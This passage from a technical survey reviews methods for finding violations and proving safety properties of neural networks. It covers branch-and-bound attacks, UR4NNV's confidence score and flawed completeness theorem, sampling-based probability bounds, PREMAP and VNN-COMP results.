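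An attack can also make a later proof easier. Zhu and colleagues look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. They first run PGD, and if it finds a counterexample at distance $\hat\varepsilon$, the nearest one is at most that far away. Their tool, Agrify, then computes the ranges of the neurons only within distance $\hat\varepsilon$ of the image. More neurons are stable on this smaller region, which leaves fewer on/off choices for the exact solver. In a worked example with three hidden neurons, only one remains unstable. Agrify was up to 69 times faster than the complete verifiers they compared it with, and the speedup was largest for networks trained on attacked images.

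### Solving one linear region at a time

PGD only uses the slope at the current point, but a ReLU network has the same slope throughout a linear region. A falsifier can therefore take a random input, record which ReLUs are on and off, and use a single linear program to find the worst input in the region with that pattern.

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, developed an attack on classifiers that optimises directly on the linear regions in this way. They expect it to be less sensitive to defences that target a network's functional properties, because it relies on the network's geometry.

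On the spike, the linear program finds the exact tip from any starting point between 0 and 0.02, however steep the sides are, and finds only zero from anywhere else. A random start therefore succeeds with probability 1%, which is twice the probability that the starting point is itself a violation but far below the ⅜ probability that an epoch succeeds. Random starting points are more likely to land in large regions, while UR4NNV's coin tosses are more likely to reach regions that require few choices.

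### Branch and bound as an attack

The methods so far choose regions without guidance. BaB-Attack, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses outer bounds to choose them. It searches the same tree of neuron states as a branch-and-bound verifier, but it aims to find a violation, so it has to get deep enough to fix most of the neurons. A verifier that always takes the case with the worst bound tends to build a wide, shallow tree.

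BaB-Attack splits the problem on several neurons at once, and α,β-CROWN computes a bound for each resulting case on a graphics processor. BaB-Attack discards the cases whose bounds prove the property. It then picks a fixed number of the remaining cases at random, with higher probability for worse bounds, and splits them again. It can also pass a promising case to a solver for mixed-integer programs, so it does not have to fix every neuron by splitting. Mixed-integer programs are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each unstable neuron has a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.

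The method also learns from near misses. It collects inputs on which a gradient attack almost changed the label and records their on/off patterns. This helps in two ways:

- *Diving.* If, say, 90% of the near misses agree on the state of a neuron, the program fixes that neuron and searches the remaining, much smaller problem.
- *Neighbourhood search.* The program starts from the pattern of one near miss, frees the neurons on which the near misses disagree most, and lets the solver find better states for them.

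Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on "hard" images, for which three strong attacks had failed and α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness. Two of those attacks used 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. The baseline gives the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Both methods had an hour per image, and the table gives mean times for successful attacks.

| Network | Violations found by the earlier attacks | Hard images | Found by the solver alone | Found by BaB-Attack |
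|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| Digits B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| Photographs C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| Photographs D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| Photographs E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| Photographs F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

BaB-Attack found 88 violations among the 3,200 hard images, and the solver found 56. The earlier attacks had already found 13,430, so the tree search added less than 1% to the total. Either most of the hard images have no violation, or their violations are too hard for this method to find as well. The experiment doesn't show which, but it suggests running the gradient attacks first.

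Their ablation test is relevant to UR4NNV because one version chooses its branches at random. On digits A, random choice found 8 violations and choice by outer bounds found 16. On digits B, they found 4 and 6. Adding the neighbourhood search to choice by outer bounds raised the counts to 20 on digits A and 31 on digits B. Outer bounds thus work better than random choice, but on digits B, the harder network, most of the improvement came from starting near inputs that had almost violated the property.

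BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN, according to Zhang's slides for a talk on the method, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*.

### Tree search ordered by likely violation

UR4NNV seems to have had no direct successor. Liang and colleagues planned to extend it to other activation functions. The 2025 falsifiers discussed here instead keep the branch-and-bound tree and explore it in a different order, so they can still prove the property if no violation exists.

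Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, give each open case a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample. Let $\hat p$ be the margin by which the outer bound satisfies the property, so that a negative $\hat p$ means "unknown". The score is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}},$$

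where $K$ is the number of ReLUs, $\hat p_{\min}$ is the most negative margin, and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to ½. A case gets $-\infty$ once it is proved and $+\infty$ once it yields a real counterexample. The depth counts because bounds deeper in the tree contain less slack, so a bad bound there is more likely to reflect a real violation.

For property A of the small network, $\hat p$ is $2.5 - 3 = -0.5$ at the root. After the first split, the case that stays open has the same $\hat p$ at depth 1 of 2, so its score is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.75$. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the depth term is tiny near the top of the tree, so the score there depends almost entirely on the bound.

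Their tool, ABONN, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known for balancing promising branches against neglected ones. At each node it follows the child with the larger value of

$$\text{score} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\text{size of the parent's subtree})}{\text{size of the child's subtree}}},$$

with $c = 0.2$. The second term grows for a child that the search has rarely visited, so a misleading bound cannot hide a branch forever.

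ABONN solved 397 of 552 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Ordinary branch and bound with the same bounds solved 230, and α,β-CROWN solved 249. ABONN's whole gain over ordinary branch and bound came from three classifiers of colour photographs, where it solved 248 problems and the ordinary search solved 76. ABONN solved slightly fewer problems than the ordinary search on the two classifiers of digits.

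*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of score in Oliva. The greedy version always follows the child with the higher score. The other version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that starts out mostly random and gradually becomes greedy. It chooses between two children by a fair coin toss with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $d$ is the difference between their scores, and otherwise follows the child with the higher score. The "temperature" $T$ starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round.

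When the difference is 0.1, the program tosses a coin 90% of the time at the start and almost never after 500 rounds, so it begins much like UR4NNV and ends as a greedy search. The table shows how many problems each tool solved within 1,000 seconds.

| Network | Problems | Ordinary search | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
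| Digits, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| Photographs, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| Photographs, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| Photographs, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |

The median speedup over the ordinary search was about 2.2 and the largest was 81. Times were about the same for properties that hold, so most of the gain comes from violated ones. Changing the order can also slow the search. On one digit problem, greedy Oliva took about 50 times as long as the ordinary search.

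It is unclear how much of this gain a gradient attack would have achieved. ABONN and Oliva were both tested on problems that required at least one split, but these problems did not have to withstand an attack. NeuralSAT starts with a random attack, but neither test includes PGD as a separate baseline. The later experiments by Ren and colleagues support the claim that order matters, since Oliva found far more violations in them than α,β-CROWN did.

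Because the annealing version of Oliva is random, running it again can also find a violation that one run missed. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues compared it with ABONN on 34 violated problems. On many of those that took over 300 seconds, ABONN found no counterexample, while repeated runs of Oliva did. For one problem they let ABONN continue past the time limit, and it still failed. As with UR4NNV's 20 attempts, a fair comparison would have to count the time for all the runs.

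*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) divides the work in the same way for physical systems controlled by software. A control program with $k$ possible paths per step has up to $k^H$ sequences of paths over $H$ steps. RampoNN computes outer bounds for whole groups of sequences, discards the groups that are certainly safe, and runs a falsifier on the rest, starting with the riskiest. In tests on a water tank and a car engine, this reduced the time needed to find dangerous behaviour by up to 98%. The method uses networks with polynomial activation functions because their outer bounds are much tighter than those of ReLU networks. A ReLU version would therefore probably discard fewer groups.

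## What can be claimed when no violation is found

A search that finds no violation does not prove that the property holds, however long it runs. It can still justify a weaker claim, such as an upper limit on the share of inputs that violate the property. UR4NNV instead reports a "confidence level" that the property holds, but this number is poor evidence of safety.

### UR4NNV's confidence level

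By the time UR4NNV computes the confidence level, it has inner polytopes $P_1, \dots, P_K$ from $K$ epochs, all inside $Y$. It also has a set $S$ of random inputs whose outputs are all allowed, since otherwise it would have returned "violated". Liang and colleagues define the confidence level as

$$cl = \frac{\#\{s \in S : N(s) \in \mathrm{conv}(P_1 \cup \dots \cup P_K)\}}{\#S},$$

where conv stands for the convex hull. The score is therefore the share of sampled outputs that fall in the hull of all the inner sets found.

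They computed it for three ACAS Xu problems, with 20 runs each. The last column of the table adds the verdicts of complete solvers.

| Property and network | Confidence level | Verdict of complete solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, $N_{1,2}$ | near 80% | Reluplex: holds on 41 of the 45 networks, timeout on the other 4 |
| 6, $N_{1,1}$ | around 40% | Reluplex: holds |
| 7, $N_{1,9}$ | around 40% | Marabou and exact stars: violated |

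The violation of property 7 appears in Liang and colleagues' own comparison of verifiers. Katz and colleagues proved property 6 with Reluplex in 50 hours. A later verifier, Neurify, needed 1.48 seconds to check it, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), so a score of 40% is a poor substitute for a proof here. (Liang and colleagues print the distance range for property 6 as 12,000 to 6,000 feet, which must be a misprint because no distance satisfies it.)

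The score is about the same for a property that holds and for one that is violated. A score of 40% would be evidence that a property holds only if it were more common among properties that hold than among those that are violated, and these two cases don't suggest that it is. Two cases are too few to be sure, but the definition of the score gives little reason to expect it to distinguish the two kinds of property.

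Liang and colleagues call the score "a preliminary reference" and recommend UR4NNV mainly for falsification. In their introduction, they go further and promise a verdict of "holds" with high confidence.

### Coverage is not safety

All the sampled outputs have passed a direct check, so those outside the hull are just as acceptable as those inside. A score of 40% means that the hull missed 60% of the sampled outputs, not that the property has a 40% chance of holding.

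In the small network, the score for property A, $y \le 2.5$, can change greatly from one epoch to the next. If the first epoch selects the negative side for both neurons, its inner set is the single value $y = 0$, which a quarter of random inputs produce, so the score is about 25%. If the next epoch selects the positive side for one neuron and the negative side for the other, its inner set is $[0,2]$ and the score rises to 100%. The property holds in both epochs, and the sampled outputs are equally good evidence for it in each.

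The score can also be high when the property is violated. In the network with the narrow spike, the property requires $f(x) \le 0.5$ and one input in 200 violates it. With the top polytope strategy, which Liang and colleagues recommend, every epoch ends with the inner set $\{0\}$. A sample of 100 random inputs has a 61% chance of missing all the violations. If it does, about 99.5% of the sampled outputs are exactly 0, so UR4NNV reports that the property holds with a confidence of about 99.5%. A narrower spike brings the score even closer to 100%.

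The convex hull is a further problem because it contains points outside all the inner sets. A sampled output between two polytopes counts as covered even if no epoch reached outputs near it. When the allowed region is not convex, as for property 3 of ACAS Xu, the hull may contain forbidden outputs even if every polytope is safe.

If the hull contained the whole reachable set, it would be an outer set, and the property would hold if the hull also lay inside $Y$. A finite number of samples can't establish that the hull contains the whole reachable set, even if all of them fall inside it.

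### The completeness theorem

Liang and colleagues support the score with a completeness theorem (Theorem 2), according to which the convex hull of the polytopes from infinitely many runs of Algorithm 1 contains all of $\mathrm{ReLU}(P)$. They conclude that UR4NNV is complete in theory, given enough epochs.

The proof first covers a single coordinate. Every vertex of the exact result is either a vertex that the algorithm keeps, the projection of one, or a crossing point that it might pick, so each should appear in some epoch. However, the farthest-point rule may exclude some crossing points, and the proof doesn't address this possibility. The proof then extends the claim to all coordinates in one sentence, and the paper applies it to whole networks without further argument.

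This extension fails because ReLU does not preserve convex hulls. Suppose the inner sets found so far are the two points $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, whose hull is the segment between them. ReLU maps the two points to $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. It maps the midpoint of the segment, $(0,0)$, to itself, and $(0,0)$ does not lie on the segment from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. So even if the hull of the inner sets contains every reachable point before a ReLU, the hull of their images may miss some reachable points after it.

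The gap can hide a violation forever. Let the input region be the triangle with corners $(-2,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The first layer passes $x_1$ along unchanged, using a large bias to keep its neuron on, and computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The later layers compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.1 - |x_1| - |h - \tfrac16|\big),$$

which reaches 0.1 at the input $(0,\tfrac16)$ and is zero except close to that point. Let the property require $y \le 0.05$.

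Only the corner $(0,-1)$ has a negative second coordinate. An epoch that takes the positive side replaces it with one of the two crossing points, $(-1,0)$ or $(1,0)$. This gives one of two triangles, and the area around $(0,\tfrac16)$ lies in neither. An epoch that takes the negative side keeps only points with $h = 0$. The hull of all these sets contains every output of the first layer, as Theorem 2 requires. But each epoch passes only its own polytope to the later layers, and $y$ is zero everywhere on each of these polytopes. No number of epochs will find the violation, and the score stays above 99% unless the random samples hit it.

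In the ACAS Xu tests, the mean score levelled off as the number of epochs grew. Liang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the exponential number of small polytopes in the reachable set. The example suggests that the search may also miss some parts of the set however many epochs it runs.

### What random samples can show

The random inputs alone support a claim with a clear meaning. Let $v$ be the share of inputs that violate the property. The probability that $n$ independent random inputs all miss the violations is $(1-v)^n$, which is at most $e^{-vn}$. If $v$ were larger than $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, this probability would be below $\delta$. After $n$ samples without a violation, one can therefore state with confidence $1-\delta$ that

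$$v \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If none of 10,000 samples violates the property, the upper limit on the violation probability is 0.03% at 95% confidence. The 95% means that, for any network, the procedure has at most a 1 in 20 chance of drawing a sample set that gives a limit below the true probability. It is not the probability that this particular network is safe.

When sampling finds no violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is still above zero, and sampling can easily miss rare violations. If one input in a million violates the property, 10,000 random samples will miss every violation 99% of the time. Finding one with 95% probability takes about three million samples.

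Sampling limits the share of inputs that violate the property only if the samples are independent and come from the distribution the claim is about. A gradient attack chooses each input based on earlier ones, so a failed attack gives no such limit, even though attacks are often better at finding violations. A share of 0.03% under uniform sampling could be much larger among the encounters an aircraft really has, and the share hardly matters if an attacker chooses the inputs.

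UR4NNV could make this kind of statement from its random inputs without running any epochs.

### Tolerance limits

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, apply the same idea to many parts of the input region. Their method, ε-ProVe, aims to list the parts where the property holds. It first adds a layer so that the network has a single output, which is non-negative exactly when the original output is allowed. It then repeats these steps:

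1. Take a box from the list of unchecked boxes, run the network on $n$ random inputs from it, and record the smallest and largest outputs.
2. If the smallest output is at least 0, label the box "safe".
3. If the largest output is below 0, label it "unsafe".
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and put both halves on the list, unless the box has reached a minimum size.

The interval between the smallest and largest sampled outputs is an inner set, because the network is continuous and has one output. An inner set cannot prove that a box is safe, so the label relies on Wilks's 1942 result on *tolerance limits*. With probability $1 - R^n$, at least a fraction $R$ of all further outputs will be no smaller than the smallest of the first $n$. This fails only if all $n$ samples come from the top fraction $R$ of the outputs, which has probability $R^n$. With $v = 1-R$, this is the same calculation as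 before.

Marzari and colleagues want at least 99.5% of every "safe" box to be safe, with an overall confidence of 99.9%. One box would need 1,379 samples. For the statement to hold for $m$ boxes at once, each needs

$$n \;\ge\; \log_R\!\big(1 - \alpha^{1/m}\big)$$

samples, where $\alpha$ is the overall confidence. For 10,000 boxes this is about 3,220, so the cost per box grows slowly with the number of boxes. They used 3,500.

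The table shows some of their results. The comparison figures come from an exact method for the two smallest networks and from a million random samples for the others.

| Problem | "Safe" boxes | Share labelled safe | Comparison | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, first network | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 |
| Two inputs, second network | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 |
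| ACAS Xu property 2, $N_{2,1}$ | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 |
| ACAS Xu property 2, $N_{3,3}$ | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |

The exact method took 234 minutes on the first network, so ε-ProVe gives a very good estimate of where the violations are with little computation by comparison.

Up to 0.5% of each box that ε-ProVe labels "safe" may still violate the property. If violations make up one input in 10,000, 3,500 samples from the whole region miss them all 70% of the time, and ε-ProVe then labels the entire region safe in its first step. The label was correct for $N_{3,3}$, but Marzari and colleagues know this because they also ran VeriNet, a verifier that can prove there are no violations.

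They also prove that ε-ProVe finds a large part of the safe inputs if those inputs can be divided into boxes of at least a certain size. This condition rarely holds for a ReLU network. For property B of the small network, part of the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is the slanted line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$, and no finite collection of boxes can exactly fill the safe region up to that line, so the shares in the table are better evidence of coverage than the theorem.

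### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction computes a set that contains the network's output for a new random input with a chosen probability. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image. These networks are too large for exact methods.

The basic procedure reduces each output to a number, such as its distance from the output for the unaltered image. One draws $m$ random inputs, sorts their numbers from small to large, and takes the one in position

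$$\ell = \lceil (m+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

as the threshold. The number for a new input is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the order. It therefore stays at or below the threshold with probability at least $\ell/(m+1)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This argument needs no knowledge of the network or of the distribution, except that the new input comes from the same distribution as the others.

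With $m = 999$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the threshold is the 990th number, and a new one stays below it with probability 99%. But this probability is an average over all the sets of 999 inputs that one might have drawn. A particular threshold may be too low. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use a guarantee with two levels:

$$\Pr\big[\,\Pr[\text{new number} \le \text{threshold}] > 1-\varepsilon\,\big] \;>\; 1 - F_{1-\varepsilon}(\ell,\, m+1-\ell),$$

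where $F_{1-\varepsilon}(a,b)$ is the cumulative beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, evaluated at $1-\varepsilon$. The inner probability concerns the new input, and the outer one concerns the inputs that set the threshold.

The right-hand side is only about 54% for the 990th number, 97% for the 995th, and 99.996% for the largest of all 999. For the largest, the formula becomes $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is the tolerance limit that ε-ProVe uses. A higher threshold gives more confidence but a larger set, which is more likely to cross the boundary of $Y$.

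Separate guarantees for each pixel weaken when they are combined to cover the whole image. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 99.9% guarantee, the 0.1% failure chances add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee for the image. Conformal prediction can treat all the pixel scores as one output, but the plain version produces a box, which tends to be far too large in so many dimensions.

To get a tighter set, the method first approximates the network with a function whose outputs can be enclosed with certainty. It then uses conformal prediction only to bound the difference between the two, and enlarges the enclosing set by that bound. An earlier version trained a small ReLU network as the approximation and computed its outer set with NNV, but ran out of time or memory when too many pixels could change. The new version needs no training. It computes the convex hull of sampled outputs and adds a "clipping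 block" to the original network to obtain the approximation.

UR4NNV also draws a hull around known outputs, but it only reports how many outputs fall inside. Hashemi and colleagues measure the errors of their approximation on further random inputs and enlarge the hull until the guarantee applies.

### Rare outputs can be far away

A set can contain 99% of the outputs and still be a bad description of the values the network can output. For the spike network, the single value 0 is a correct answer at the 98% level, because 99% of inputs produce exactly 0. The guarantee holds even though other inputs produce values up to 1.

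Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples it takes to rule out such errors in continuous-time systems with a random starting state. They aim to compute a set accurate to within a distance $r$, meaning that every reachable state is within $r$ of some point in the computed set, and every point in the computed set is within $r$ of some reachable state. They also point out that convex-hull methods avoid missing regions only by filling in holes and merging separate parts.

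Without further assumptions, no number of samples is enough, since the reachable set may have arbitrarily thin spikes. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues therefore require that the set of starting states have no thin parts, that the sampling distribution not neglect any region, and that the system stretch distances by at most a known factor $e^{LT}$ over the time $T$. Even then, for any method based on independent samples there is a system in this class on which it fails with probability above $\delta$ if it has fewer than

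$$\frac{e^{nLT}R^n}{2^{n+1}r^n}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

samples. Here $n$ is the number of dimensions and $R$ is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set.

Suppose we want an accuracy of a tenth of $R$ with 95% confidence, and the system hardly stretches distances. The formula gives about 3,600 samples in five dimensions, 11 million in ten and $10^{14}$ in twenty. If the system doubles distances, we need $2^n$ times as many samples.

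The proof does not cover methods that choose new samples based on earlier ones. In the paper's experiments with a robot arm, such a method needed fewer samples, but the number still grew with the dimension in the same way.

The formula does not apply directly to a ReLU network, which is not a system of this kind, but the geometric difficulty is the same. The limit $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ on the violating share, where $n$ is the number of samples, does not depend on the dimension, however. Sampling can therefore show that violations are rare whatever the dimension, but in high dimensions it cannot rule out violations far from the outputs already seen.

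### Proving that a share of the inputs is safe

Outer bounds can also limit the violating share, and they do so with certainty. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes an inner set of *safe inputs*, a part of the input region on which the property certainly holds. The inner sets discussed so far consisted of outputs.

Suppose the property requires $g(x) \ge 0$, where $g$ is the network with a suitable last layer. A linear-bound method such as CROWN provides a linear function $\underline g$ with $\underline g(x) \le g(x)$ on the whole region. The inputs in the region with $\underline g(x) \ge 0$ are therefore safe, and they form a polytope. If $Y$ has several inequalities, each adds one side to the polytope.

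An ordinary verifier uses only the minimum of $\underline g$ and returns "unknown" if that minimum is negative. PREMAP also uses the rest of $\underline g$. For property B of the small network, $y \le 1.5$, the bound $y \le x_1 + 2$ proves that every input with $x_1 \le -\tfrac12$, a quarter of the square, is safe.

Splitting on neurons, as in branch and bound, increases the share of inputs proved safe. After a split on the first neuron, the bounds from the search tree for property A prove that inputs with $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$ are safe where $z_1 \le 0$ and that those with $3x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ are safe where $z_1 \ge 0$. Together these make up 62.5% of the square. Splitting on the second neuron as well makes all the bounds exact and raises the share to its true value of 85.9%. Property B is violated, so no verifier could return "holds" for it, but these bounds prove that at most 14.1% of the inputs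 violate it.

PREMAP tunes the slopes $\alpha$ and the multipliers $\beta$ to enlarge the proved region, whereas an ordinary verifier tunes them to raise the worst bound. It splits the case with the largest volume of safe inputs that still lack a proof, and it estimates these volumes from random samples. Unrepresentative samples can lead to poor splits but cannot make a polytope include unsafe inputs, because the linear bounds are valid whatever the samples.

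For three control networks, the researchers asked whether the correct action is certain for at least 90% of the inputs in a given scenario:

| Network | Polytopes | Seconds | Share proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 6 | 5.6 | 90.8% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 11 | 12.1 | 90.0% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 120 | 429.5 | 90.0% |

The method is sound for such claims, and with neuron splitting it is also complete, because the polytopes become exact once every unstable neuron is fixed as active or inactive. The proof assumes exact volumes, which take a lot of computation in high dimensions, but the printed algorithm compares an estimated volume with the required share. Two of the three results are at the 90% limit, where a small error in the estimate could reverse the answer.

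The share of the input region covered is also a weak guide to robustness when there are many inputs. For one digit classifier with pixel changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that cover an estimated 100% of the region, but this doesn't prove the property because the estimate comes from random samples. Gradient attacks look for violations in corners where every pixel is in the worst half of its range. With 784 pixels, such a corner takes up only one part in $2^{784}$ of the region, so random samples will almost certainly not detect that the polytopes omit it.

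A proven upper limit on the share of inputs that violate the property is usually much looser than a statistical one. For the collision avoidance network, PREMAP proves that at most 9.2% of inputs can violate the property, while 10,000 random samples with no violation would give a limit of 0.03% with 95% confidence. But PREMAP also describes the safe inputs explicitly as polytopes, so a designer can restrict the system to those polytopes, where the property is guaranteed to hold.

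### Certified starting states for control systems

The same combination of inner and outer sets works when a network controls a moving system. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), the task is to find states from which the system is certain to reach a goal despite disturbances. The method has to compute an inner set of these states, because a set that is too large would include states from which the system may miss the goal.

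The method selects a box of states and computes an over-approximation of the states the system can reach from it. If that over-approximation lies inside the goal, every state in the box is certain to reach the goal. Because the over-approximation may include states the system can't reach, the method can reject a box whose states all reach the goal, but it never accepts a box containing a state that doesn't.

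CRISP, the most successful method for proposing a box, starts from a dense, evenly spread sample of states. It tests each one, computes the convex hull of those that reach the goal, and takes the largest box inside that hull. The hull could contain states that don't reach the goal, for the same reason as in UR4NNV, but the forward check catches them before the box is accepted.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CRISP with BURNS, the only earlier tool for inner sets of this kind, whose results they do not count as certified. On the simplest system, an actuated cart, BURNS found sets up to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's but took about four times as long. On a model of a car, BURNS never found a set with positive volume, while CRISP found one for each of the three network sizes.

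To prove that the system reaches its goal, FABRIC computes outer sets forwards for most time steps and certified inner sets backwards from the goal for the rest. The proof succeeds if the last forward set lies inside the earliest backward one. For the smallest car controller, this proof took 281 seconds, compared with 1,303 for forward analysis alone. For the smallest cart controller, it took 10.9 seconds, compared with 2.0 for forward analysis alone, because the backward steps added work to an analysis that was already easy.

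## Speed, coverage and wrong verdicts in current tools

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020, and its results are the best public evidence of what current verifiers can decide. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines that cost the same to rent, so hardware differences distort comparisons of running times much less than they do across individual papers.

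A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points and a wrong verdict loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses (93.75%) are right. On each benchmark, a group of related problems, the best tool gets 100 and the others are scored in proportion. A tool with a negative total on a benchmark gets 0 for it, so heavy penalties on one benchmark do not affect its score on the others.

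The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" has to supply a counterexample. A wrong "holds" is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the published error counts are lower bounds.

Seven tools took part in VNN-COMP in 2025 and thirteen in 2026. The table shows some of the 2026 results on the main set of 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

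| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Holds | Violated | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
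| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, in second place, is new. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, shows how much can be done without branch and bound. It runs a gradient attack, computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither settles the problem. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the violations that any tool can find are therefore easy to find, and branch and bound is mainly needed for proofs.

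### ACAS Xu

The competition uses 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had reached a 12-hour limit on some of the same properties. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum decided all 186 problems, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 are violated. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck did the same, so ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes between the best tools.

Running times still differ. On the first few problems in the 2025 results, nnenum, which uses star sets, took between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds. α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds, of which around 6 were startup time. The competition has given no bonus for speed in the last two years, so the scores do not reflect this difference.

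SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, and its gradient attack found 38 of the 47 violations. The first result is better evidence about outer bounds without splitting than the comparison by Liang and colleagues, which contained only one property that holds.

SobolBox found 43 of the 47 violations in 2025 without using the network's structure. It runs the network on evenly spread inputs (a Sobol sequence) and uses a standard optimiser to push the most extreme outputs further. UR4NNV refuted 39 of 43 violated properties on a similar set of ACAS Xu problems, nearly the same share. The two tests used different machines and time limits, but they give little reason to think that following branches finds more violations on ACAS Xu than well-spread samples do.

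### Problems that stay undecided

Many problems on larger networks remain undecided, though network size is a poor predictor of which ones. The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2025 results, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
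| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ReluSplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 5–3,000 | 151 | 20 | 49 |

α,β-CROWN decided all 18 problems for VGGNet16, by far the largest network here. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons unstable. It left 75 of the 200 vision transformer problems undecided, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller and have only two or three layers. They contain softmax functions and products of neurons, which need looser bounds than a ReLU.

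These shares also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, and for the transformers they also removed images on which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. The share of undecided problems would be lower on ordinary test images.

ReluSplitter makes problems harder without changing what the network computes, by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. One way to do this uses the identity

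$$t = c + \mathrm{ReLU}(t-c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c-t),$$

which is true for every $t$ and $c$. If a neuron is always on, its output is just its input $t$. Replacing it with the right-hand side, with $c$ somewhere in the middle of the range of $t$, gives two unstable neurons and the same output. A verifier that treats the two separately then has slack where there was none.

α,β-CROWN decided 129 CIFAR-100 problems in 2025 and 160 of 200 in 2026, although the two years may not have used the same images. In 2026 it found 33 violations, the same number as SuperSimple, so branch and bound added proofs but no further violations.

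A 2026 benchmark shows why undecided problems matter. Its designer trained six image classifiers to be robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. The table gives results for two of the classifiers, which differ only in width, for pixel changes of up to 2/255.

| Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
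| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

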